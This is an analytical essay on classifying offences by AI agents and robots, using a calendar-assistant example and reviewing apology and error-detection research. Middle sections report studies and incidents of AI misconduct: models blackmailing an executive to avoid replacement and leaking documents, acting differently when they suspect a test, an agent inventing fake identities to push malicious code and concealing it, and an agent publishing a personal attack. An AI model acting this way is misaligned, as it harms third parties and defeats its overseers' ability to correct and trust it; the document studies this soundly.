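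Tewari and Lindgren's robot normally followed the person's lead when motives conflicted. In one scene, someone who felt unwell wanted to have breakfast instead of discussing it, and the robot dropped the subject. If the robot had a reason to pursue its own aim, it apologised before interrupting. It tried persuasion in an evening scene, where it kept urging someone with back pain to contact the nurse until the person agreed. Harland and colleagues' review matches the four causes with the four dialogues in order, which would make persuasion the remedy for conflicting goals. Tewari and Lindgren don't pair them this way, and a designer who relied on the review's summary might build a robot that argues with people whenever they disagree.

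Tewari and Lindgren assumed that the robot's overall aim came from the person's own wish to stay well. The arguments about back pain were therefore about means and timing, or about a conflict between what the person wanted that evening and what might be good for them. One older viewer objected to the means and timing, saying that a robot whose goal was to reduce pain shouldn't remind people of it while they were watching television.

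The viewers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Five described a conflict of motives, while seven thought the robot had failed to understand what people were doing or wanted. Twelve noticed the breakdowns in the script, and the others found the conversations natural. A robot that interrupts deliberately, for a reason it has judged good enough, can look to an observer much like one that fails to recognise it is interrupting. They need different corrections, because better sensing would help only the second.

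Viewers also disagreed about the apology. Some found it polite and similar to what a person would do. Others thought it unnecessary because the robot shouldn't have interrupted. They saw the decision to interrupt as the offence, and the robot was apologising while carrying that decision out.

### Robots that need people to move

Giving way is harder for a robot that can't do its job unless somebody moves. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) compared 15 ways a robot could handle this in each of two online studies. In the first, 61 people imagined blocking a cleaning robot's path while loading luggage into station lockers. In the second, 93 people imagined that a robot needed to vacuum the kitchen while they were preparing for a party at home that started in 15 minutes. Participants in both studies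 watched short videos of the robots, read what each one said or did, and chose whether to move at once, move, finish their task first, or stay where they were.

At the station, the robot apologised by saying, "I am sorry to bother you. Please clear the way." About 86 per cent of people said they would move without first finishing what they were doing, much the same as when the robot thanked them. Only 41 per cent said so when it ordered them out of the way and grew louder to attract bystanders' attention. Commands and threats made some people refuse outright, especially at home. In the kitchen study, nine participants said they would switch the robot off if it took a negative approach.

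However, people may move for a robot and still feel wronged. At the station, people's willingness to comply was unrelated to how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour. When it behaved badly, they were more likely to comply if they thought it had more power. In the kitchen, people were more willing to move if they found the robot's behaviour acceptable, and less willing if the robot seemed powerful. Babel and colleagues suggest that people in public may give way to a request they don't accept because they feel weaker and know that others are watching. A robot that treated compliance as approval would therefore miss offences in situations where people feel least able to object.

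In both settings, participants found none of the strategies more acceptable than a robot that waited. Four people in the kitchen study also said they would tell the robot to drive around them. Babel and colleagues define a goal conflict as one in which the two parties' goals are mutually exclusive, but if the robot could clean around someone and clean the remaining patch later, the goals might hardly conflict. The results are evidence of what people think they would do, and they are imprecise for any single strategy because, on average, only 20 people rated each one in the station study and 32 in the kitchen study.

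Harland and colleagues call these apologies preemptive because they came before the imposition. They think such apologies may excuse an offence that the agent can't avoid if it is to reach its goal, or one that might result from trying something new. They report that a further study by Babel's group, from 2022, found a robot's request more acceptable and the robot more trustworthy when it added that the interruption would be short. If that is true, the person can take it into account before responding.

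An apology in advance doesn't always leave the person a choice. Participants rated the kitchen robot's "Please excuse the interruption, but you have to leave the kitchen for it" neutral and "Would you be so kind and would leave the kitchen for that?" positive. The sentences differ in several ways, but only the second is a question. A calendar assistant can also ask instead of apologising. "Could you take a call on Thursday evening?" leaves the decision to the user, whereas "Sorry, I've booked your evening" is an apology for a decision the assistant has already made.

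### When a conflict becomes an offence

The employer and the user wanted different things before the assistant booked anything, and the assistant wronged nobody merely by facing that conflict. Whether it commits an offence depends on how it responds. It might do so if it decides without the right to, hides the conflict, or leaves someone worse off without asking them, and any of these might be enough.

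Justified refusal is a good test of these conditions. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, propose that a robot should ask five questions before it carries out an instruction:

1. Do I know how to do it?
2. Am I able to do it?
3. Can I do it now, given my other goals?
4. Does my role oblige me to do it for this person?
5. Would it break any rule or principle?

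In one demonstration, a person tells a small robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. It refuses because there is no support ahead, but walks once the person promises to catch it. In another, the robot refuses to switch off its obstacle detection because the speaker has no authority to order this. New information can reverse the first refusal, but only someone with the authority to give the order can reverse the second.

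Suppose the user tells the calendar assistant to send her colleagues an approval in her director's name, though he never gave one. The assistant refuses and tells her why. This delays her by a day, and the assistant didn't ask whether she would accept the delay. The refusal doesn't wrong her, because she had no claim to what she asked for, just as she had none when it refused to tell a client that she was ill. So imposing a burden on someone without asking is not enough for an offence.

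An AI assistant's refusal to forge an approval can be justified by other people's claims, even if software has no right of its own to refuse. A human colleague who refuses is protecting her own integrity, whereas the user's company pays for the assistant to do as it's told. But the director is entitled to decide what he approves, and the colleagues are entitled to rely on his decision. If the assistant refused to book a client merely because it found his emails unpleasant, nobody's claim would support the refusal, and the assistant would have made a decision that belonged to the user.

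Suppose the assistant refuses to send the forged approval but falsely says that the approval system is down. The refusal is still justified, but the user has a new complaint, because she may spend the afternoon waiting for the system to recover. Hiding the conflict can therefore make a proper decision an offence. Withholding a reason is different, because if the assistant tells a colleague that three o'clock is unavailable without mentioning the medical appointment, he still knows he can't have that time and can ask for another.

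An agent can overstep simply by making a decision that it has no right to make, even if it hides nothing and the user loses nothing. Suppose a user has told her assistant to ask before moving calls. If it moves one without asking, it has overstepped, even if she prefers the new time and it tells her about the change.

| What the assistant does | Lacks standing? | Hides the conflict? | Imposes a cost without asking? | Offence? |
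|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to forge the approval and explains why | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refuses, and says the system is down | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves a call to a better time despite an instruction to ask | Yes | No | No | Yes, a minor one |
| Fills the free evening because the employer told it to favour meetings | Disputed | Yes, if it doesn't tell her why | Yes | Disputed if it tells her |

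An agent that meets none of these conditions can still offend by its manner. The station robot may be entitled to clean, and it may be open about its goal and ask people to move, but it will probably cause offence if it threatens to call security. That offence is better explained as a breach of social norms.

### Whose instructions come first

Standing is disputed in the case of the lost evening because the employer and the user both have some claim to instruct the assistant. Companies that develop large AI models now publish rules for whose instructions take priority. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of December 2025), rules that nobody may override come first, followed by OpenAI's other system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally defaults that any of them can change. Text in emails, web pages and tool output has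 no authority by itself. If a client writes "book her in for Saturday", the assistant should treat this as information about what the client wants.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (the businesses that deploy the model), and then users, though this is not a strict order. Claude should follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator doesn't state one. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not use it to work against them. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests.

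Under either set of rules, an assistant would probably follow the employer's general preference for meetings, which could have an ordinary business reason. The user's complaint about that preference is then mainly against her employer. But if she asks why she lost her evening and the assistant invents a reason, the employer's higher rank doesn't justify the lie.

The first version of the *Model Spec* (May 2024) included an example of such a conflict, in which a business wants its customer service assistant to retain customers and a user wants to cancel. The assistant may make an offer to keep the customer, but if the user declines, it should explain how to cancel.

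Ranking businesses above users does not settle every conflict. Two colleagues who share an assistant may both be users. Anthropic says each may have authority over different matters, such as a project's design and its budget, as in any complex organisation. When a request conflicts with a user's own interest, Anthropic wants Claude to care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. An assistant following this advice might ask the user once whether she really wants to delete the medical appointment, then delete it if she says yes.

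### When models defend a goal by harmful means

These rules help only if a model follows them when its goal is at stake. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the Anthropic researchers Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the main experiment, the model managed a company's email and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was adopting a strategy that conflicted with this goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

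Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement, though nobody had suggested blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

The researchers then tested the goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. Either one alone led some models to blackmail, but models almost never did so when neither was present. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor that shared their assigned goal. Every model leaked more often when the company's direction conflicted with that goal. Instructions against such harmful behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

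This is an extreme case of an assigned task conflicting with the wishes of the people the agent works for, and an odd one, because the same company set both the task and the new strategy. Most employees would take a new strategy as a change to their instructions, but the models often treated the old goal as something to defend against the company that had set it. The wording may have encouraged this by making the goal the model's primary purpose. An honest objection to the new strategy would have wronged nobody, but the model chose blackmail, which makes this a case of intentional unethical action as well.

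The rates don't measure how often agents blackmail people in real use, and the researchers said they knew of no such case. They deliberately left the models few ways besides blackmail to protect their goal, and showed them the compromising emails. The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was a test.

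Later models have done better on these scenarios. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported much less of this behaviour than in earlier models. However, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition. The improvement may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the tests.

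Another way to reduce the harm is to give the agent a better option. Francesca Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, reran the blackmail scenario with ten models and 66,600 samples. Without safeguards, the average blackmail rate was 38.73 per cent. It fell to 1.21 per cent when the models could report their concern through a channel outside the executive's control that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The channel didn't remove the conflict, since the reviewers might still reject the model's goal, but it gave the decision to people with the authority to make it. The calendar assistant could do something similar by holding the Thursday slot provisionally and asking the user and her employer which of them should give way.

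## Whether the three kinds form one classification

Milder offences can belong to more than one of the three kinds, as the blackmail in Anthropic's tests can. A strict classification puts every case into exactly one class, so it must divide cases by a single principle, and the three kinds don't share one.

The three kinds are defined by different things, so one action can fit all three. A social norm violation is defined by the standard the agent broke. An intentional unethical action is defined by a standard and a state of mind, because the act must be morally wrong and the agent must have chosen it. "Conflicting goals" refers to a cause and doesn't specify what the agent did about the conflict. Sorting road accidents into "speeding", "deliberate ramming" and "icy road" would create the same overlap, since a driver can deliberately ram someone at 90 miles an hour on ice.

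### One act of all three kinds

Suppose a client on a group call asks whether anyone could join another call on Thursday evening. The user's employer has told her calendar assistant to favour meetings, but she has told it that she wants the evening free. The assistant tells everyone that she has offered to take the call, expecting her to find it awkward to contradict this in front of a client. It has broken a norm against volunteering a colleague in public and told a deliberate lie, and the offence came from a conflict between the employer's goal and the user's.

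Changing a detail can remove one label and leave the others. If the assistant had misheard her and believed she had offered, it would not have lied. If it had sent the same false claim to the client privately, it would not have put her on the spot in public.

The goal conflict is harder to remove without also removing the lie. A time that suited everyone would remove the conflict, but the assistant would then have no reason to lie. On the functional reading of intention, an agent deceives its user as a means to an end, because honesty would serve its aims less well. If the user wants the truth, no available action fully serves both of them. A deliberate wrong against the user therefore nearly always involves a goal conflict, as the false report about the client's message does.

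There are exceptions. An agent might lie from habit, or overlook an honest option that would have suited it just as well. It can also wrong somebody else on the user's behalf. If the assistant had forged the director's approval at the user's request, it would have shared the user's goal and wronged the director.

### Offences outside the list

Harland and colleagues name negligence, along with incompetence and lack of integrity, as a deficiency that can lead to an offence, but none of their three kinds covers it. If the user asks whether the client has had the warning, the assistant might say yes without checking its record. This isn't an intentional unethical action, because the assistant hasn't chosen to deceive her and, for all it knows, the answer is true. Their goals don't conflict, since checking would have served both equally well. It may not violate a social norm either, because the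 office may have no custom on the matter.

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, makes finer distinctions, with four levels of culpability: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and disregards it, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. The assistant was reckless if it registered that it hadn't checked and answered anyway, and negligent if it never registered this. "Intentional", defined as choosing a wrong as an end or a means, covers only the first level.

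An agent can also commit a moral wrong without knowing it. Suppose the assistant learned scheduling from two years of old bookings, and the people who made those bookings tended to give callers with foreign names later slots. The assistant now does the same. This wrongs those callers, but the assistant didn't choose the unfairness as an end or a means. There is no goal conflict either, because it would have lost nothing by treating everyone alike. It may not even have breached a norm of the office, because it copied what the office does.

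Disappointment is less clearly a gap in the classification. Harland and colleagues mention the frustration users feel when a system can do less than they expected. The user who missed a dinner because the assistant couldn't read a scanned invitation had reason to be annoyed, but whether anyone wronged her depends on what she knew. If the assistant told her it couldn't read the scan, she could have read it herself. If it skipped the scan without telling her, it may have been careless. If its makers advertised that it could read scans, they misled her. A classification needs a place for disappointment partly so that an agent doesn't mistake every limitation for a wrong.

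### Standard, state of mind and cause

Recording the three things separately removes most of the overlap and leaves room for the missing cases.

| What the assistant does | Standard broken | State of mind | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a meeting under the wrong date | Doing the job correctly | Unaware | A slip |
| Reads out the user's medical appointment | Social norm of discretion | Unaware that it would embarrass her | No rule about who is listening |
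| Says a message has gone out after seeing that it hasn't | Moral rule against deception | Chose to deceive her | Its aim of pleasing her conflicted with her wish for the truth |
| Says the message has gone out without looking | Duty to check | Reckless or negligent | It skipped a step |
| Fills her free evening | Her claim to her own time, which her employer may dispute | Foresaw her loss, if it had a record of her wish | Her employer's instruction conflicted with her wish |
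| Announces falsely that she has offered to take a call | Social norm and moral rule | Chose to deceive and pressure | The same conflict |
| Offers callers with foreign names later slots | Moral rule against unfair treatment | Unaware | Biased bookings in its data |
| Cannot read a scanned invitation | None, unless she had reason to think it could | Depends on whether it knew its limits | Missing ability |

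The third and fourth rows show why state of mind needs its own column. In both, the assistant gives the user the same false information and the client gets no warning. Making the assistant check its record could fix the fourth case but not the third, where it had already checked.

Each of the original kinds is a pattern in this table. A social norm violation is any row with a social norm in the first column, whatever the other two contain. An intentional unethical action has a moral rule in the first column and a choice in the second. A goal conflict is identified by the third column alone. A row can therefore match all three kinds or none of them.

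People can still disagree about how to fill in the table, but they can at least see which entry they disagree about. The user and her employer would fill in the first column differently for the lost evening, and a user who regards medical privacy as a moral matter would change the second row. The columns are also not fully independent, since a deliberate deception usually involves a conflict too.

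### What other schemes leave out

Mayer and colleagues' grounds of trust (ability, integrity and benevolence) sort offences by what the offended person concludes about the offender. This helps to predict how she will treat the assistant afterwards. But it leaves out which standard the assistant broke, so a breach of office manners and a serious wrong can both look like a lack of benevolence. It also leaves out the cause. If she decides that the assistant doesn't care about her, its makers still won't know whether to change the employer's instruction or the assistant's own aims.

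Some researchers reduce the scheme to two classes, competence and integrity. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021), a thesis on robots' technical failures, traces this division to Kim and colleagues (2004), who argued that people weigh evidence about the two differently. One good performance suggests real ability, and people can dismiss a bad one as bad luck. But one lie counts for more than one honest answer, because even dishonest people often tell the truth.

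That argument supports separating the wrong date from the false report. But without benevolence as a class, the lost evening has no obvious place, because the assistant was competent and may have followed its principles exactly. Kim and colleagues also used the division to advise apologising for failures of competence and denying failures of integrity, but that advice is unreliable. Zhang recounts a 2009 study by Utz and colleagues in which eBay buyers found a plain apology more believable than a denial for both kinds of failure. Bansal and colleagues (2015) found apology better for all three of Mayer's grounds after a breach of privacy.

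Researchers can put the same error in opposite classes. According to Harland and colleagues, a framework by Marinaccio and colleagues (2015) classes slips, lapses of attention and deliberate violations as failures of integrity, and memory lapses and mistakes as failures of competence. In a 2023 study of robot errors, Zhang and colleagues started from that framework's slips and lapses but classed them all as failures of competence. Perhaps this is because inattention suggests that a person doesn't care enough, which makes less sense for software. Under the 2015 framework, accidentally entering 15 May instead of 14 May is in the same class as knowingly breaking a rule, so the class doesn't show whether the act was deliberate.

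Service research, which studies how businesses deal with customers, sorts failures by where they occur. In an outcome failure, the customer gets the wrong result. In a process failure, something goes wrong while the business is providing the service, such as when it can't carry out a request. Some researchers add interaction failures, where communication is difficult. The wrong date is an outcome failure, the unreadable invitation is a process failure, and reading out the appointment is probably an interaction failure.

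These classes may help in choosing a remedy. Harland and colleagues report two studies in which a robot's human-like appearance (Choi and colleagues, 2021) or jokes at its own expense (Yang and colleagues, 2023) affected how people judged its recovery from process failures, but not from outcome failures. They suggest that process failures may hurt people's feelings more. But two studies that used all three classes reported no notable differences between the classes, so the evidence is thin. The classes also don't take the assistant's state of mind into account. Lying about the message and failing to look would go into the same class, because the result for the client is the same.

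Other service researchers distinguish between the ways a request can fail. Lv and colleagues (2022) separate a customer whose request the system rejects from one whom it ignores because it can't process the request, and recommend an apology rather than thanks for the second. Benner and colleagues (2021) separate misunderstanding a request from not understanding it at all. They recommend an apology for a misunderstanding, but put more weight on solving the problem and giving information when the system has understood nothing. These distinctions would help with the scanned invitation but not with the lost evening, because in that case the assistant understood the employer.

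Cahya and Giuliani define social norm violations by the standard broken, but define their other two classes, planning errors and execution errors, by the stage of action that went wrong. Reading out the appointment is therefore both a social norm violation and a planning error, since the assistant correctly carried out an inappropriate plan. Tewari and Lindgren's four classes are more consistent because all of them are causes of breakdown, but they group an honest refusal with a lie if both come from conflicting motives. The other four-class schemes have different gaps. Reason's includes deliberate violations but no offended party, while Tolmeijer and colleagues' includes users but has no class for a system's lie.

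Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the field's schemes are disjoint and that nobody has established where they align. The schemes are hard to align partly because researchers designed them for different purposes, such as predicting trust, choosing compensation or finding a fault in a robot.

### Fake identities in a security test

*Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a real case that matches all three kinds. The institute gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

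In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

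The table needs more than one entry for the standard. The agent committed moral wrongs by trying to deceive a person and to expose the project's users to harmful code. It also broke the hosting platform's terms of service, and inventing supporters violates the customs of any project that relies on honest review.

The agent's state of mind is harder to establish. The fake identities were a means of getting approval, so on the functional reading the agent intended to deceive whoever reviewed the code. But AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that coincidences led the agent to conclude that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise. If so, it intended to deceive a reviewer but not a bystander, though it could still have been reckless about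 whether he was one. Investigators could rerun the task with clear evidence that the maintainer was an outsider and see whether the agent still deceived him.

AISI says the agent acted this way to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. As they understood it, the task conflicted with AISI's limits. In other runs, the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution. It could have pursued the task within AISI's limits, so a goal conflict can't fully explain its conduct.

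The label "conflicting goals" also draws attention to the wrong person. Under the definition used so far, a goal conflict is between the agent and its user, which here was AISI. But the agent tried to deceive the maintainer, who had given it no task and had no part in the test.

AISI accepts some responsibility. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. This lapse belongs in a separate row, with AISI as the offender, because the agent's choice and the institute's lack of care both help explain what happened. AISI's remedies include tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that the task is solvable as intended. They address the causes without requiring AISI to determine what the agent believed.

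### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal because the project was not accepting contributions from AI in that area. The agent's blog then carried a long personal attack on him. Mossdorf gives an independent account of the dispute in *WTF*, written for the German news site heise.

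Shambaugh's own account, the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator said he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, as The Decoder also reported. He had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, and when it told him about the criticism, he told it to act more professionally. He kept it running for six days after the attack. The agent had instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right, but none to attack anyone. It could edit these instructions, and the operator didn't know when some lines had appeared.

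Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cites its 59 hours of continuous activity and a difference in style between its posts and the operator's. However, nobody can verify the operator's statement, and the operator could have sent instructions at any time during those hours. These are informal estimates by the person the post attacked, though he publishes the evidence on each side.

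The post wronged Shambaugh in the same way on all three explanations, but its classification depends on which one is true. If the agent acted alone to shame him into accepting its code, it chose the attack as a means, and the operator was at least careless. If the operator ordered the attack, the operator made the main choice. If a human wrote everything, there was no AI offence to classify. Shambaugh argues on The Shamblog that the degree of autonomy hardly matters to the people such attacks target, since personal harassment is now easy to produce either way. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next attack, because rewriting an agent's instructions won't stop an operator who wants to attack someone.

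### Examples and detectors

Harland and colleagues can fairly reply that they offered the three kinds as examples, not as a classification. One good example would have been enough to separate offences from errors, and examples may overlap. A list of things that disturb sleep can correctly include noise, coffee and night shifts, even though some people drink coffee on night shifts.

The examples cause problems if a developer builds a detector that must assign exactly one of them to each case. It might label the AISI case "conflicting goals", and engineers would correct the task prompt without investigating the deception. Allowing several labels would solve the overlap, but the biased scheduling would still match none of them, and the detector might report that nothing was wrong.

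A detector therefore needs a classification that guides what happens next, even if it isn't a neat partition. The agent can compare its conduct with the standard and use it to identify who was entitled to expect better, who may be a third person like the maintainer. The cause helps the agent establish its own part in the offence and decide what to change. Its state of mind determines what an honest explanation has to admit and whether the user should keep relying on the agent's reports about itself.

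The agent will rarely know all of this at once, so the classification must also let it leave some entries blank. If the calendar assistant finds that it reported an unsent message as sent, it can immediately tell the user that her client has not been warned. It can leave open whether it lied or failed to check until someone has examined the record.

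## Detecting an offence from people's reactions

An agent can notice an offence by watching the people it might have offended. It looks for signs of displeasure, then for something it did recently that could have caused them. If the calendar assistant reads out the medical appointment and the user flinches, reading it out is the likely cause. If she frowns at a letter from her bank, nothing the assistant did explains the frown, so it should keep quiet.

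Detecting offences from people's reactions is attractive because nobody has to write down all the office's norms beforehand. The agent can tell from the user's face or words when it has fallen short of her standards. But this depends on her noticing the offence and showing a reaction, and on the agent reading that reaction correctly.

### The Act-Assess-Apologise agent

In 2023, Harland and colleagues built a simulated agent they called Act-Assess-Apologise. After each action it observes the user. If she is upset, it checks whether its recent actions could be the reason, and if so it apologises and changes its priorities.

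The agent is a cleaning robot in a living room laid out as a grid. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and keeping track of which ones earn points. It has three objectives:

- Task: collect the rubbish and return home. The robot earns 50 points for finishing and loses one for every step.
- Table: don't leave the table out of place. Moving it costs 50 points, which the robot regains if it puts the table back.
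- Cat: don't run over the cat's tail. This also costs 50 points, and the robot can't undo it.

Harland and colleagues wanted the robot's objectives to conflict, because a robot that could satisfy them all would have nothing to apologise for. They designed two rooms in which the robot can't finish the task without disturbing either the table or the cat. In room A, the short route disturbs the table and the longer one disturbs the cat. In room B, it is the other way round.

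The robot trained for 4,000 episodes before it interacted with any user, cycling through eight settings of its priorities to learn a range of Pareto-efficient policies. After training, an apology only switches it from one of these policies to another, so it can adapt to a new user without more training.

### How the robot ranks its objectives

The robot chooses by thresholded lexicographic ordering, which compares options on one objective at a time, in order of priority. Each objective has a threshold, a score that counts as good enough. The robot first compares its options on the task, ignoring any points above the threshold. If they tie, it compares them in the same way on the table, and if they still tie, on the cat. If they tie on all three, it compares their full scores in the same order.

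In symbols, let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be an option's expected scores for the task, the table and the cat, and let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the thresholds. The capped score for each objective is

cᵢ = min(Uᵢ, Tᵢ)

The robot gives each option the list (c₁, c₂, c₃, U₁, U₂, U₃). It prefers the option with the higher number at the first place where two lists differ. If an objective's threshold is at or below the worst possible score, every option gets the same capped score, so that objective has no effect until the robot compares full scores.

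Here is how this works in room A, if we simplify by comparing whole routes instead of single actions.

| Option | Task | Table | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route (5 steps) | 45 | −50 | 0 |
| Long route (15 steps) | 35 | 0 | −50 |
| Never finishing | −999 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the thresholds are 35 for the task, −50 for the table and 0 for the cat. The capped scores are (35, −50, 0) for the short route and (35, −50, −50) for the long one. They differ first on the cat, so the robot takes the short route and moves the table. If the user objects and the table's threshold rises to 0, the capped scores become (35, −50, 0) and (35, 0, −50). They now differ first on the table, so the robot takes the long route.

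Never finishing loses in both cases because it does badly on the task. But if the task's threshold drops to −1,000 and the other two thresholds are 0, all three options tie on the task, and never finishing wins because it leaves both the table and the cat alone.

### Blame and apology

The user is also simulated. Harland and colleagues tested four versions of her: one minds about the table, one about the cat, one about both and one about neither. She becomes upset whenever something she minds about happens.

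The robot blames itself for disturbing the table if the table is out of place, this happened recently, and the user became upset at the same step. It uses the same rule for the cat. The robot then fills in a template that acknowledges the user's reaction, names the cause and promises to give that objective priority. If that objective already has priority, the robot tells the user that it can't improve further. It apologises at most once per episode because an apology doesn't put the table back.

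The table below shows how accurately the robot apologised, with the number of apologies in brackets. Each range covers only the starting settings in which the robot apologised at least once. The paper's averages are not comparable with one another, because some include a setting with no apologies as zero and another leaves such a setting out.

| What upsets the user | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
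| The table | 90–95% (345) | 90–100% (12) |
| The cat | 8–29% (86) | 94–100% (78) |
| Both | 10–59% (345) | 99–100% (800) |

Accuracy was lowest in room A for the user who minded only the cat. Harland and colleagues think this is partly because the table and the cat are close together there, making it harder to tell which of them upset her. They suggest the robot could ask the user whether its apology was justified. It could also learn from the times when she stayed calm although the table was out of place. These count against the table as the cause, but the robot did not use them.

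High accuracy did not guarantee better behaviour. With the user in room B who minded about both, the robot gave 800 apologies, the maximum possible. It correctly identified the cat as the problem, apologised, and ran over the cat again in the next episode. In their later review, Harland and colleagues distinguish apologies that return the offender's behaviour to what the victim expects from apologies that change the victim's expectations to match the behaviour. The robot's apologies were of the second kind because they admitted that it couldn't improve, which is useful for the user to hear once but probably not many times.

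In room A, the robot often protected the table by giving up on the rubbish. It never learned the long route in any of its ten training runs. Instead it learned to waste time, in some cases by repeating a useless action for 1,000 steps. When the user minded about the table and the robot started with settings that put the task first, its task completion rate fell by 70 percentage points after it apologised. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for an agent to abandon its task when the alternative is serious harm. Moving a table is hardly serious harm, and the experiment couldn't show how much abandoning the task would bother a user, because none of the four simulated users minded about the rubbish.

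The experiment also left out the hardest part of the method. The robot always knew the user's mood, and only its own conduct could upset her, so it could never mistake distress about a bad day at work for a reaction to something it had done. The results therefore show how well the robot assigned blame under ideal conditions, but not how often it would apologise to someone who was upset about something else.

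### Reading real faces

*On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) used real people's reactions to a robot arm (HRI is human-robot interaction). It combined three studies with a total of 73 participants. The arm handed over pipes for building a table, passed ingredients to someone following a recipe, or repeated a task that the person had just demonstrated. The researchers had planned its errors, such as handing over the wrong pipe.

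People reacted visibly to about 80 per cent of the 126 errors, on average three seconds after the error became clear. Software measured small facial movements, such as raised cheeks and tightened eyelids. Three times a second, a neural network used these measurements to judge whether the person was reacting to an error. The system raised an alarm when enough of these judgments indicated a reaction. It missed 31 per cent of the errors and raised an average of 1.1 false alarms per trial. It did worst on the pipe task, where it missed 61 per cent.

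Facial reactions did come sooner than spoken ones. In the pipe task, people took about 12 seconds on average to report an error aloud, but their faces began to change seven to eight seconds before they spoke. That might be enough time for a robot to stop before it made things worse.

Stiber and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.31 per cent for a separate program. It used people's reactions to errors in the cooking task to identify whether the robot had been reading out the recipe or the person had been following a written one. The result shows that people's faces respond differently in the two settings, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would notice that it had made an error.

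Their working system adds two checks to its reading of faces. It ignores any alarm raised while the robot is still, because in this task the robot could only make an error while moving. This is a basic way of checking for a recent action. The system also asks the person whether something went wrong before it tries to fix anything, since people's faces react to pleasant surprises too.

The errors that drew no visible reaction are a problem for any system of this kind, because a person can be affected without showing it. In *Robot apology as a post-accident trust-recovery control strategy in industrial human-robot interaction*, Fratczak, Goh and colleagues (2021) used virtual reality to study how an industrial robot might recover people's trust after an accident. They point out that a robot that can't seriously injure anyone may still affect people's wellbeing, trust and performance. A worker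 might not flinch but keep further away from the robot afterwards. A calm face is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, just as people's willingness to move for the station robot was weak evidence that they found it acceptable.

### Detecting inappropriate behaviour

An agent needs to recognise when it has done its job in an objectionable way, as well as when it has made an error such as handing over the wrong pipe. Zhou (2025), in *Perceived Appropriateness*, studied how appropriate people found a robot's movements in narrow spaces, where someone often has to give way. A program could judge this with 63 per cent accuracy without information about people's emotions and attention. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent with software's estimates of both, and to 79 per cent with the participants' own reports instead.

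The program did better when people stated their feelings, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in recognising those feelings. But an agent that could get people to report their feelings could simply ask whether its behaviour bothered them.

Zhou also found that people mostly wanted the robot to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. A robot in a corridor may therefore be able to put things right without knowing which rule it broke. The calendar assistant has no single remedy. Falling silent whenever someone frowned would help after it read out the medical appointment, but not after it entered a wrong date.

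In a thesis about a humanoid robot playing a game, Loureiro proposes a two-step design that an agent could use to tell offences apart. The first program detects errors, and the second classifies each one as a social norm violation or a technical failure. Both use the person's gaze, head movements and facial expression, along with the robot's recent actions. If the first program misses a norm violation, the second never examines it.

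### The ERR@HRI competitions

Since 2024, researchers have compared error detectors in a series of competitions called ERR@HRI, in which every team works with the same recordings. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) used recordings of a robot coaching 23 people on their wellbeing. Teams tried to detect the robot's mistakes, the users' awkwardness, and breakdowns in the interaction.

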